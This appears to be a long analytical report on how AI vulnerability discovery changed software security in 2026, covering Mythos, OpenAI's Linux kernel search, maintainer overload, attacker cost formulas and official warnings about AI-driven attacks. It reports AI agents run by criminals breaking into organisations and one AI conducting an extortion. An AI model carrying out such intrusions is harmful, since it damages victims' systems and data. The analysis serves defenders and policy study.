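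It is harder to say how much of the jump is due to Mythos. Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. Anthropic points out that Mythos found over ten times as many in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. But Mozilla had meanwhile built a system that runs many searches in parallel, tests each suspected flaw on the running program, removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system.

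Over 100 people contributed code to the repair effort, and Mozilla says the work took long days over several months. Few open-source projects have nearly that many people available.

### The Linux kernel

Most of the world's servers run Linux, so flaws in its kernel affect many organisations. According to TechSpot (2026), kernel releases were fixing nearly 2,000 CVE entries each by September, up from about 500 each between versions 6.9 and 6.19. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, so that is roughly 900 fixes a month.

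The rise doesn't mean the kernel has become less safe, because the kernel's counting rule inflates the number and a better search will turn up mistakes that have been there for years. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who presented the graph, had already objected in July when a commentator drew conclusions from the volume, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*. Administrators still have to decide which of those 432 entries affect their machines.

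The largest single search came from OpenAI in November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed 948 kernel flaws in one run and drafted a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The system had identified 1,724 flaws and showed that it could exploit 948 of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes the news site Axios.

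Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, which leaves about 630 that were not. The cost was therefore about $1,270 per confirmed flaw, or $1,900 per flaw not already under discussion. Neither figure includes the pay of the engineers who built the system or the time of the maintainers who receive the results. "Patched" in the headline is also an overstatement, because OpenAI drafted patches that the kernel's maintainers then have to review and release.

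### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos can do?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence with the researcher Timothée Chauvin. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different answers for developing exploits and for finding flaws.

The case for a leap in exploit development is strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

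Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate strong models, so it counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations, mostly large technology companies and software projects. The counts exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A large part of the increase could come from higher spending rather than better models, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing, and nobody had spent that much on searching with earlier models.

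The best evidence against Mythos being a leap comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low. Epoch counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts one of them as an ordinary bug. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that Mythos did better than the earlier tools, and Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for any tool to find.

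Epoch thinks Mythos's practical advantage lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Garrity's figures suggest that its judgement of severity still needs correcting, even if it has improved. Schneier goes further than Epoch and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The public evidence doesn't settle that, because a fair comparison would have to give two models the same code and budget.

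### What is scarce now?

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding flaws for a living, predicts in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents will soon replace most human flaw-finding. Experts used to concentrate on prestigious targets such as browsers and leave routers, printers and hospital systems alone. Agents aren't limited by boredom, so people can now use them on any target.

Ptacek put the argument to veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. One expected layered defences to keep attacks difficult even where flaws are easy to find. Another pointed out that many of the best techniques have never been written down, so models trained on published work may not learn them. Mozilla's experience gives some support to both Ptacek and the second researcher. According to Epoch, Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers but had not seen it find an entirely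 new class of flaw.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, accept that AI has made suspicions cheap, and argue that the scarce resource is now the work of confirming and repairing. They set this out as a simple sum. If *G* is the cost of generating all the candidates, *K* the cost of checking them, *N* their number and *s* the share that are real, then

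cost per confirmed flaw = (*G* + *K*) / (*N* × *s*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that each possible flaw a model reports costs $10 in tokens and takes an engineer an hour to check at $100, and that half of them are real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $220. Free tokens would lower that to $200, while raising the share of real flaws to 90% would lower it to $122. The drop in false alarms that Epoch describes could therefore matter more than any fall in token prices.

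Pesoli and colleagues then add the costs of judging a flaw's impact, preparing a fix, and getting maintainers to review and release it. Ptacek also asked whether projects could keep up with a steady supply of verified, serious flaws. The two sides differ mostly in emphasis. It is still unclear how much of the checking and repairing AI will also take over.

AI already does some of the repair work. OpenAI's Linux system tested its own findings and drafted the patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, attributes most of the progress in the latest kernel to AI-written fixes. One part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. If the same happens in other projects, writing a fix will soon stop being the slow step, but somebody will still have to decide whether the fix is safe to release.

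### The strain on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. A flaw report costs almost nothing to generate with AI but can take hours to check, so even a fairly accurate stream of reports can overwhelm a small team. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. In the autumn, Linux kernel maintainers, who have far more resources than most, said they were "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

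Companies that scan their own code have an easier time fixing the flaws they find. Anthropic's customers used one of its scanning tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws reported to them. The customers' total includes flaws of any severity, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's explanation is still plausible. A company can fix its own code immediately, but an outside finder has to contact a volunteer and wait.

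AI developers have started paying for some of the work their models create for software maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the fix. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the first five-day sprint covered 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted. Trail of Bits put its whole security research team on the sprint, so it may be hard to repeat across thousands of projects. Anthropic says it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

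Distributors have also had to release updates faster. Canonical, which makes the popular Linux version Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

### Reward programmes and the public database

Many software companies pay outsiders who report flaws to them. Google's programme paid more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024, as Pesoli and colleagues note. These programmes relied on detailed reports taking skill and effort to write, which kept the number of bad ones down. A model can now write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

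*Vulnerabilities and exploits* (Chauvin) describes bug bounty programmes responding by asking for a working demonstration instead of a long written report. Google changed its rules for Android and Chrome in this direction in April 2026. Requiring a demonstration shifts much of the checking to the person seeking the bounty, and a demonstration is harder to fake. But models are also getting good at producing demonstrations, so the new rule will filter out false reports without much reducing the number of true ones.

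The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has cut back more sharply on its work for the National Vulnerability Database, which it runs. It used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE entry, and security teams rely on those details to decide what to patch first. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has added them only to priority entries, which SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* lists as flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. All other entries still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority.

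NIST (2026) attributes this change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. AI was not the main cause, since the backlog began in early 2024, two years before Mythos. NIST's staff completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had therefore already given up on analysing every submission when the flaws that AI found from April onwards arrived.

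NIST will reconsider an entry if a user emails to ask. It no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. That organisation may be the software's maker, which knows the code best but has a reason to play down the flaw. Kip Boyle, a security trainer quoted by SecureWorld, supports the change and thinks companies should care more about whether attackers are using a flaw than about its score. A company as small as Marlow would probably notice only that its security scanner gave less clear information about which updates were urgent.

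### How many flaws are left?

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in software that AI has already searched. Chauvin guesses that Mythos, together with earlier models and older tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe ones in the code it reviewed. Chauvin reasons that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code, and that nobody had properly searched most of these programs before. If the estimate is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. Chauvin makes exceptions for some kinds of flaw, including weaknesses in the design of encryption systems and flaws that depend on precise timing.

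Repeated searches of the same program would test such a guess. OpenAI's Linux run comes closest to this on a large program, and the search doesn't look close to finished. Many people had been using AI to search the kernel for months, but about two-thirds of the flaws OpenAI confirmed were not yet under public discussion.

This is weak evidence. Other researchers may have reported some of those flaws privately, and OpenAI was using a newer model than Mythos, on code that changes every week. There is also a bias in the other direction, because similar models tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Even a large overlap between the two searches would not prove that the program had few flaws left.

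Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. Its scans at that point covered only parts of the code, chosen partly by human judgement. It plans to have models check each change as programmers submit it, so that fewer new flaws enter the code.

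## Do cheaper attempts mean more attacks?

A flaw does no damage until somebody attacks through it, and many attackers are only in it for money. The test *p* × *V* > *c* leaves out the work after a break-in, such as bargaining and laundering, which costs them something only when an attempt succeeds. With *m* for the cost of turning access into money, the attacker's sum becomes

expected gain per attempt = *p*(*V* − *m*) − *c*

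### What an attempt is worth

If one attempt in 20 succeeds (*p* = 5%) and a success brings in $2,000 (*V*), an attacker with no costs after the break-in takes in $100 per attempt on average and profits if an attempt costs less than that. If turning the access into money costs $1,500, each success leaves only $500, and an attempt must cost less than $25 to be profitable. A $60 attempt would therefore be profitable only for the first attacker. Both limits fall within the range of costs for AISI's simulated attacks, which ran from about $1 with a cheap model to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

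The same sum gives the smallest victim worth attacking, because *V* has to exceed *m* + *c*/*p*. With *p* still at 5%:

| Cost of an attempt | Smallest worthwhile victim if *m* is zero | Smallest worthwhile victim if *m* is $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10,000 | $11,500 |
| $25 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $10 | $200 | $1,700 |
| $1 | $20 | $1,520 |

An attempt that takes a skilled person a day might cost $500. Replacing that person with a $10 agent lowers the limit in the last column from $11,500 to $1,700, which exposes many small firms. Cutting the price again, from $10 to $1, lowers the limit by only another $180, because by then it depends mostly on the cost of cashing in on a successful attack.

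### Firms that were never worth the effort

Murphy and Stone worry about trailing-edge organisations, which had a form of "security by obscurity" because they weren't worth an attacker's time. They argue that a shortage of trained attackers kept these organisations safe, and cite the ransomware gang Conti as evidence. Conti had unfilled jobs with demanding skill requirements, so it could probably have attacked more victims with more staff.

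Firms came to rely on this protection without noticing it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies that escape attack one year see no reason to spend more the next, and they tend to raise their budgets sharply only after a break-in. If attackers' costs fall quickly, many firms will learn about it from their first serious incident.

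Attackers may have left most firms alone for another reason, such as fear that too much damage would provoke a government crackdown. In that case, cheaper attempts would change little. Murphy and Stone respond that restraint gets harder to coordinate as more people attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause shortages. Restraint may last longer in countries whose governments want to avoid diplomatic trouble and so pressure their own criminals to hold back, as Murphy and Stone say Russia and China do.

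A firm can also lower *p*, the attacker's chance of success. In the example where an agent costs $10 per attempt and a successful attack brings in $2,000 but adds $1,500 in later costs, the attacker gains an average of $15 per attempt at a 5% success rate. If basic precautions cut the rate to 1%, the attacker loses an average of $5. Small firms therefore don't need a bank's defences to become unattractive again to attackers who choose victims by profit.

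There is little direct evidence so far that attackers are turning to smaller victims. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for 54% of reports in a City of London Police assessment for 2025–26 (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The police think low security budgets make these firms targets. But that was only 175 reports in a year. Nearly all British firms are small or medium-sized, so the 54% share suggests that attackers still hit larger firms at a higher rate, or that larger firms are more willing to go to the police.

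### The work after the break-in

The cost *m* includes people's time, which a gang can't always buy more of. If each victim takes 20 hours of bargaining and laundering, five criminals working 40 hours a week can handle ten victims a week. At a 5% success rate, they need 200 attempts a week to get those ten. If cheap agents let them make 2,000 attempts, they get 100 break-ins but still have time for only ten. They would presumably pick the ten richest victims and abandon the rest or sell access to them.

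As long as gangs lack the people to follow up on break-ins, cheap attempts may lead to many more break-ins at small firms without many more ransom demands. The firms would still have to investigate, repair their systems and tell their customers, but gangs' income would grow more slowly than the number of firms they break into.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. Only about $250,000 reached the attackers' ransom account, according to Murphy and Stone, so victims lost around $16,000 for each dollar paid. North Korea was probably behind the attack, and nobody knows whether money was the main aim. A security expert also cut the attack short. Even so, the case shows that attackers can infect a large number of computers without making much money from them.

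AI could reduce *m* as well. Murphy and Stone expect it to help criminals sort stolen files faster and pick out the valuable ones. Healey cites researchers who documented a ransomware attack in which an AI ran the entire extortion. If such systems cut *m* from $1,500 to $500, the attempt in the first example would be profitable at any cost below $75, up from $25. The attacker would gain $50 per attempt, compared with $9 from cutting the token bill from $10 to $1. One documented case doesn't show that AI can do this work reliably, or that victims will pay as readily when AI does it.

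The sum applies less to spies and saboteurs, who don't need to turn access into money and may accept a loss on every attempt. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. Cheaper inference would therefore lead most of these groups to do more of what they already do.

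### Flaws and attacks up to September 2026

By late summer 2026, AI was finding many software flaws, but attacks had not grown to match. NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and 99.4% of the flaws were new, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). The same round-up of industry research found that attackers still relied mainly on deceptive messages, stolen passwords, wrong settings and exposed services.

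Google's figures allow the closest comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

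That is nearly 18 newly exploited flaws a month, up about two-thirds from between 10 and 11. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found an increase of almost 100%, perhaps because Google compared the same months of each year. Exploitation was therefore growing nearly as fast as disclosure in proportion, but the absolute increase was much smaller. Almost 5,700 more flaws were published in August than in January, while about seven more a month were newly exploited than in 2025. Google's researchers said that attackers were quickly turning dangerous published flaws into attacks, but that there had been no flood of new zero-days.

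However, Google's total counts exploited flaws, not attacks. A flaw that attackers use against 10,000 companies counts once, the same as a flaw they use against one. Attacks could have risen sharply between January and August without changing the total.

Research by VulnCheck also pointed to a lull. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was for now helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. But attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. Whitehouse highlights an analysis that found attackers had exploited 3,769 of 253,912 catalogued flaws, or 1.5%. The flaws that AI discovered had also been public for less time, so the 1% may still rise.

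Microsoft's annual threat report for July 2025 to June 2026 counts only intrusions that its own incident responders investigated. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a public-facing application in 24% of these cases, up from 15% a year earlier. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages, rose from 7% to 23%. These are shares, so they can't show whether the number of intrusions went up. If the team had handled half as many cases as the year before, 24% would be fewer break-ins than the previous year's 15%. The sample also leaves out most firms like Marlow, which would never hire Microsoft's investigators.

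Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks and VulnCheck all sell security products. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but it influences which counts they publish and how they describe them. Their figures also sometimes differ. Microsoft expected about 72,000 CVE entries in 2026, while Google's monthly totals were already on track for more than 90,000, assuming no month before July fell below January's figure and August's pace continued. Microsoft may have made its estimate before the summer surge.

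Healey quotes a press summary in which several measures of cybercrime had about doubled since 2025. The individual figures vary widely, with intrusions into cloud services up 35% and malicious packages in public software libraries up 75%. Crime was clearly rising before the autumn, but far less sharply than the number of Firefox or Linux fixes.

### Japan's October

Japan has the best public count of actual break-ins. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. In autumn 2026 the commission published preliminary totals for the first time, which Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) both report. Dividing the totals by the number of days gives the following rates:

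| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate had tripled by September, then rose fivefold in October. Of the 830 October incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four affected more than 10 million. The widely quoted total of 260 million people since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for every incident that affected them.

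One attack can produce many reports, because when attackers break into a cloud provider, each customer whose data they reach may have to file its own. *Double Trouble* says such incidents are becoming more common. Duplicates alone are unlikely to explain the jump, though. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 160 reports in 16 days instead of 830, so about 670 would have to be duplicates to account for the whole rise. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how many were.

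Under the reporting rule, companies report a break-in after they discover it, which may be months after it happened. Companies that read about other victims may also have checked their own systems and found old intrusions. But the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the full number is higher.

The evidence linking the rise to AI is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, and the commission's totals don't separate those that did. The totals also don't show whether attackers had moved on to smaller firms. The companies that Xinhua names, including Sony Life Insurance, the airline All Nippon Airways and the operator of the Muji shops, are large, but large companies are also more likely to make the news. The size of the incidents doesn't settle the question either, because a leak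 at a large company can affect few people.

### The warnings of November and December

On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI tool that attackers had been using since at least August against targets from banks to hospitals. On 24 November the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving tools that security testers originally built to probe their own networks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that ARTEX was the tool drawing the most attention and was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission.

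Cost was central to the NCSC's explanation. It said attackers could now work fast and persistently at low cost by combining these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is the clearest official support for the idea that cheaper attempts lead to more attacks. But it is a judgement by people who handle incidents, not a statistical test, and the word "marked" is hard to quantify.

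The NCSC was describing attacks carried out with AI, which could rise without increasing the total if gangs that used to break in by hand switched to AI agents. Japan's figures help because they cover all unauthorised access, whatever tools the attackers used. The timing in Britain and Japan also matches, though that doesn't prove the same tools were responsible in both countries.

Counting AI attacks is difficult for investigators too. Current tools are noisy and easy to spot, so AI attacks probably make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. An attacker who uses AI to plan a break-in or write software for it may leave no sign of having used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, hackers increasingly build new software for each attack,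 which makes it harder to link attacks to known groups.

Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave the agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent broke in within 90 minutes. This is the kind of reduction in *c* that the argument needs, because the attacker did little beyond choosing the target. However, CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the story, and one case doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

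In the first week of December, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools on federal, state and local government bodies and on critical infrastructure. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports this alongside a second FBI notice, issued on 5 December. The FBI said AI campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims, announced no arrests and didn't say how many attacks there had been. It did list 102 internet addresses linked to the activity, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Defenders can check for these addresses, but the number of addresses doesn't measure the amount of activity.

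The FBI also wants a person to approve payments. This raises *m* in the attacker's calculation, because an automated attack that has broken into a company's accounts still has to get past someone who might question the payment.

British and American agencies share intelligence, so their warnings are not independent. They also want organisations to improve their security, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But the NCSC tempered its warning by adding that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which a company selling a new defensive product would be less likely to say.

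That autumn, in the weeks before the FBI's notice, outages disrupted Microsoft services and several American federal agencies. Officials blamed technical problems for most of them, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. According to Johnson, some of the outages seem to have come from organisations rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. Counting every outage as an attack would therefore include some that defenders caused themselves.

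### Old weaknesses, new attacks

The attacks the NCSC saw used no new weaknesses. The FBI describes attackers gaining full control by combining several small mistakes in how an organisation set up its systems. The rise Google reported came mainly from flaws that the software's makers had already published and fixed. Attackers began exploiting many of those flaws within days of publication. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's publication, according to data from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

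Murphy and Stone point out that there were always more usable weaknesses than attackers had time to use. Finding more flaws therefore adds little, just as a sixth open window doesn't help a burglar who already has five. More attackers, or faster ones, would make a difference. AI increases the number of known flaws when it finds them and the capacity to attack when it takes over the labour, and the record of autumn 2026 fits the second effect much better than the first.

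The number of flaws discovered and the number of attacks can change independently. If Mozilla finds and fixes a flaw before any attacker knows of it, the discovery count rises even though the danger has fallen. An attack that uses a forgotten password adds to the attack count but not to the CVE catalogue, because nobody has discovered a flaw in any program. Fixing flaws in the Linux kernel also doesn't protect a company that left its customer database open by mistake.

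The lack of a matching rise in September was only weak evidence that AI's discoveries were harmless, because attackers already had enough flaws to exploit. The rise since then is also only weak evidence that the discoveries are being used in attacks. If attackers start using them on a large scale, Google's count of exploited flaws should grow much faster, and zero-days should make up more of the increase. Microsoft thinks well-funded attackers may be stockpiling zero-days that AI helps them find, in which case the count would understate the danger until they used them.

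### The worm years as a guide

Healey thinks the best guide to the near future is the period from 1999 to 2004, when worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) repeatedly disrupted the internet. SQL Slammer, released in January 2003, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes and infected practically every vulnerable machine. It only flooded networks with traffic and carried no code meant to do harm. Even so, the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week, at a cost of millions of dollars. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, or roughly $40 billion a year.

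The argument depends on a distinction between vulnerability and deception. A spy after one company's secrets needs deception to get in unnoticed and stay there for months. Attackers who don't much care whom they hit, such as most ransomware gangs and states that want widespread disruption, only need many vulnerable targets. Healey expects AI to make these indiscriminate attacks dominant again, while long, quiet operations against well-defended targets stay hard.

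The worms also show a limit of the attacker's sum. There was no easy way to make money from a break-in in those years, so the sum would have predicted almost no attacks. But amateurs often wrote worms for amusement or bragging rights, and *m* doesn't restrain people who don't plan to make money. The sum also doesn't measure harm. The WannaCry worm earned its makers roughly a dollar per infected machine but caused billions of dollars in damage. If cheap agents give the same reach to people without a financial motive, a forecast based on criminal profits will be too low.

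Comparing worms directly with AI agents is risky. A worm spread fast because nearly all computers had the same flaw, while the NCSC and the FBI describe mistakes that differ from one organisation to the next. An agent can handle that variety, which a worm couldn't, but it takes longer. The agent in Argentina took 90 minutes on a single victim, nine times as long as the Slammer worm took to cover most of the internet.

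A worm also cost its author nothing once released, because each infected computer searched for the next one. An agent run through a paid service costs money for every attempt, so attacks should grow with attackers' budgets and falling prices rather than multiply within minutes. This advantage for defenders would shrink if attackers could run the models on computers they had stolen access to.

Healey's comparison also implies that the wave will pass. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, likens the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears out the old, neglected software that fed it. The worm years ended partly because Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees worked on security. That remedy suited a problem concentrated in one company's product, but today's attackers get in through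 unpatched software and wrong settings at thousands of separate organisations, which no single company can fix.

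## Does the side that spends more on AI win?

If attackers and defenders can buy the same models by the token, security could become a contest of budgets. Breunig argued this in April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He said that to harden a system, its owner has to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses to decide which computer adds the next entry to its ledger. Computers guess numbers until one finds a number that satisfies a rule, so the computer that can make the most guesses is the most likely to win.

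### The bidding war

On this view, cheaper tokens don't save defenders money. Suppose a working exploit for Marlow's mail software would sell for $50,000. A rational attacker would spend up to that much on tokens to find one, which buys 50 billion tokens at $1 per million or 500 billion at 10 cents. The software's maker has to match the larger search, so it still spends $50,000. Breunig concludes that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of defence.

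The claim depends on AISI's test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, in which no model given the full 100 million tokens showed diminishing returns. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress did not plateau as the token budget grew, but each doubling added only about the same amount of progress, as on AISI's shorter tasks, so returns per token did diminish.

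With returns like these, a small lead in spending gives little advantage. A side that outspends its rival by 10% gets only about 4% of the progress that a tenfold increase would bring. But some abilities appear only with large budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

The test also measured only attack, and nobody repaired the simulated network between attempts. The results show that an attacker who uses more tokens gets further through a network with known weaknesses, but not how many tokens the network's owner would have needed to find and fix those weaknesses first.

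### A limit that money can't raise

Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough guesses will always solve a Bitcoin puzzle, whereas a weak model may never find a given flaw however many times it tries. A program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths to examine, and once repeated searches have covered the ones the model can analyze, further progress depends on the model's intelligence.

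Sanfilippo's example is an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that exists only because several small mistakes combine. A weak open-weight model he tried flagged some of the mistakes but didn't understand why they mattered together. He adds that mid-level models are less likely than weak ones to report a problem there, because they invent fewer faults but still can't find the real one. He expects the side with better models, and earlier access to them, to win.

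Tests by AISI and Irregular partly support this view. Both older and newer models did substantially better with larger budgets, but the older ones gained less from the largest budgets. Money therefore seems to matter most when both sides have models that can do the job. A defender with a frontier model may find flaws that an attacker with an open-weight model couldn't find at any price, but only until open-weight models catch up, which currently takes four to seven months.

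### One search, many attackers

Breunig's rule also doesn't specify whose spending to count. If ten criminal groups search Marlow's mail software for flaws, each pays for its own search. The software's maker pays for one search, and every flaw it fixes is closed to all ten groups, so it may not need to outspend them combined.

Users can share the cost of that search too. If 5,000 customers each pay £10 towards it, the maker has £50,000 to spend on tokens, far more than Marlow could spend checking a mail program of its own. Breunig uses this argument to defend open-source software. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy prefers to have AI agents rewrite simple pieces of shared code, but a company that does this loses the benefit of everybody else's checking. Breunig concedes that attackers will also spend more on popular code, because a flaw in it gives them more victims.

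### The flaws that only the attacker finds

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their spending together. Its model counts the zero-days an attacker ends up with.

Take a program with *N* flaws. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability *a*, and the defender finds it, independently, with probability *d*. The attacker has a usable zero-day only after finding a flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability *a* × (1 − *d*). Adding this up over all the flaws gives

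expected zero-days = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally well, the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker keeps | Gain to the attacker from finding one more flaw | Loss to the attacker if the defender finds one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 18.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
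| 75% | 18.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

More searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. When each side finds only 5%, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds, while nearly all the flaws the defender fixes are ones the attacker would have missed. An extra find is then worth 19 times as much to the attacker as to the defender. At 95% the ratio is reversed, because the defender has already fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

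The model contradicts Breunig's rule when coverage is low. If a defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds two can expect one of them to be a zero-day the defender missed, even though the defender has done 25 times as much work. To expect one zero-day, the attacker has to find ten flaws if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore object to describing the offence-defence balance as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence, because the ratio changes with the amount both sides spend.

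They see the same pattern in land warfare. A short defensive line leaves gaps that an attacker can march through, and lengthening it brings little benefit until it covers nearly the whole border. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier and failed this way in 1940. But some contests never come to favour the defender. A warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptor missiles, so if both sides keep adding missiles, more of the attacker's get through.

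The formula also works for many attackers. If ten groups each find 5% of the flaws independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw. Together they hold about 38 different zero-days if the defender also finds 5% of the flaws, and two if the defender finds 95%. One search by the defender protects everyone, so better coverage reduces every group's total by the same proportion.

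Counting zero-days measures only one kind of success. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists others, including the extent of the damage and how much either side gains by attacking. One flaw in a program that runs on every server could do more harm than twenty in a program few people use. The formula also leaves out attacks that need no zero-day, such as those using the stolen passwords and unpatched flaws behind most of the incidents in autumn 2026. Chauvin expects AI to help attackers most in live break-ins, and thinks this problem could last long after the supply of zero-days shrinks.

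### Same model, same flaws

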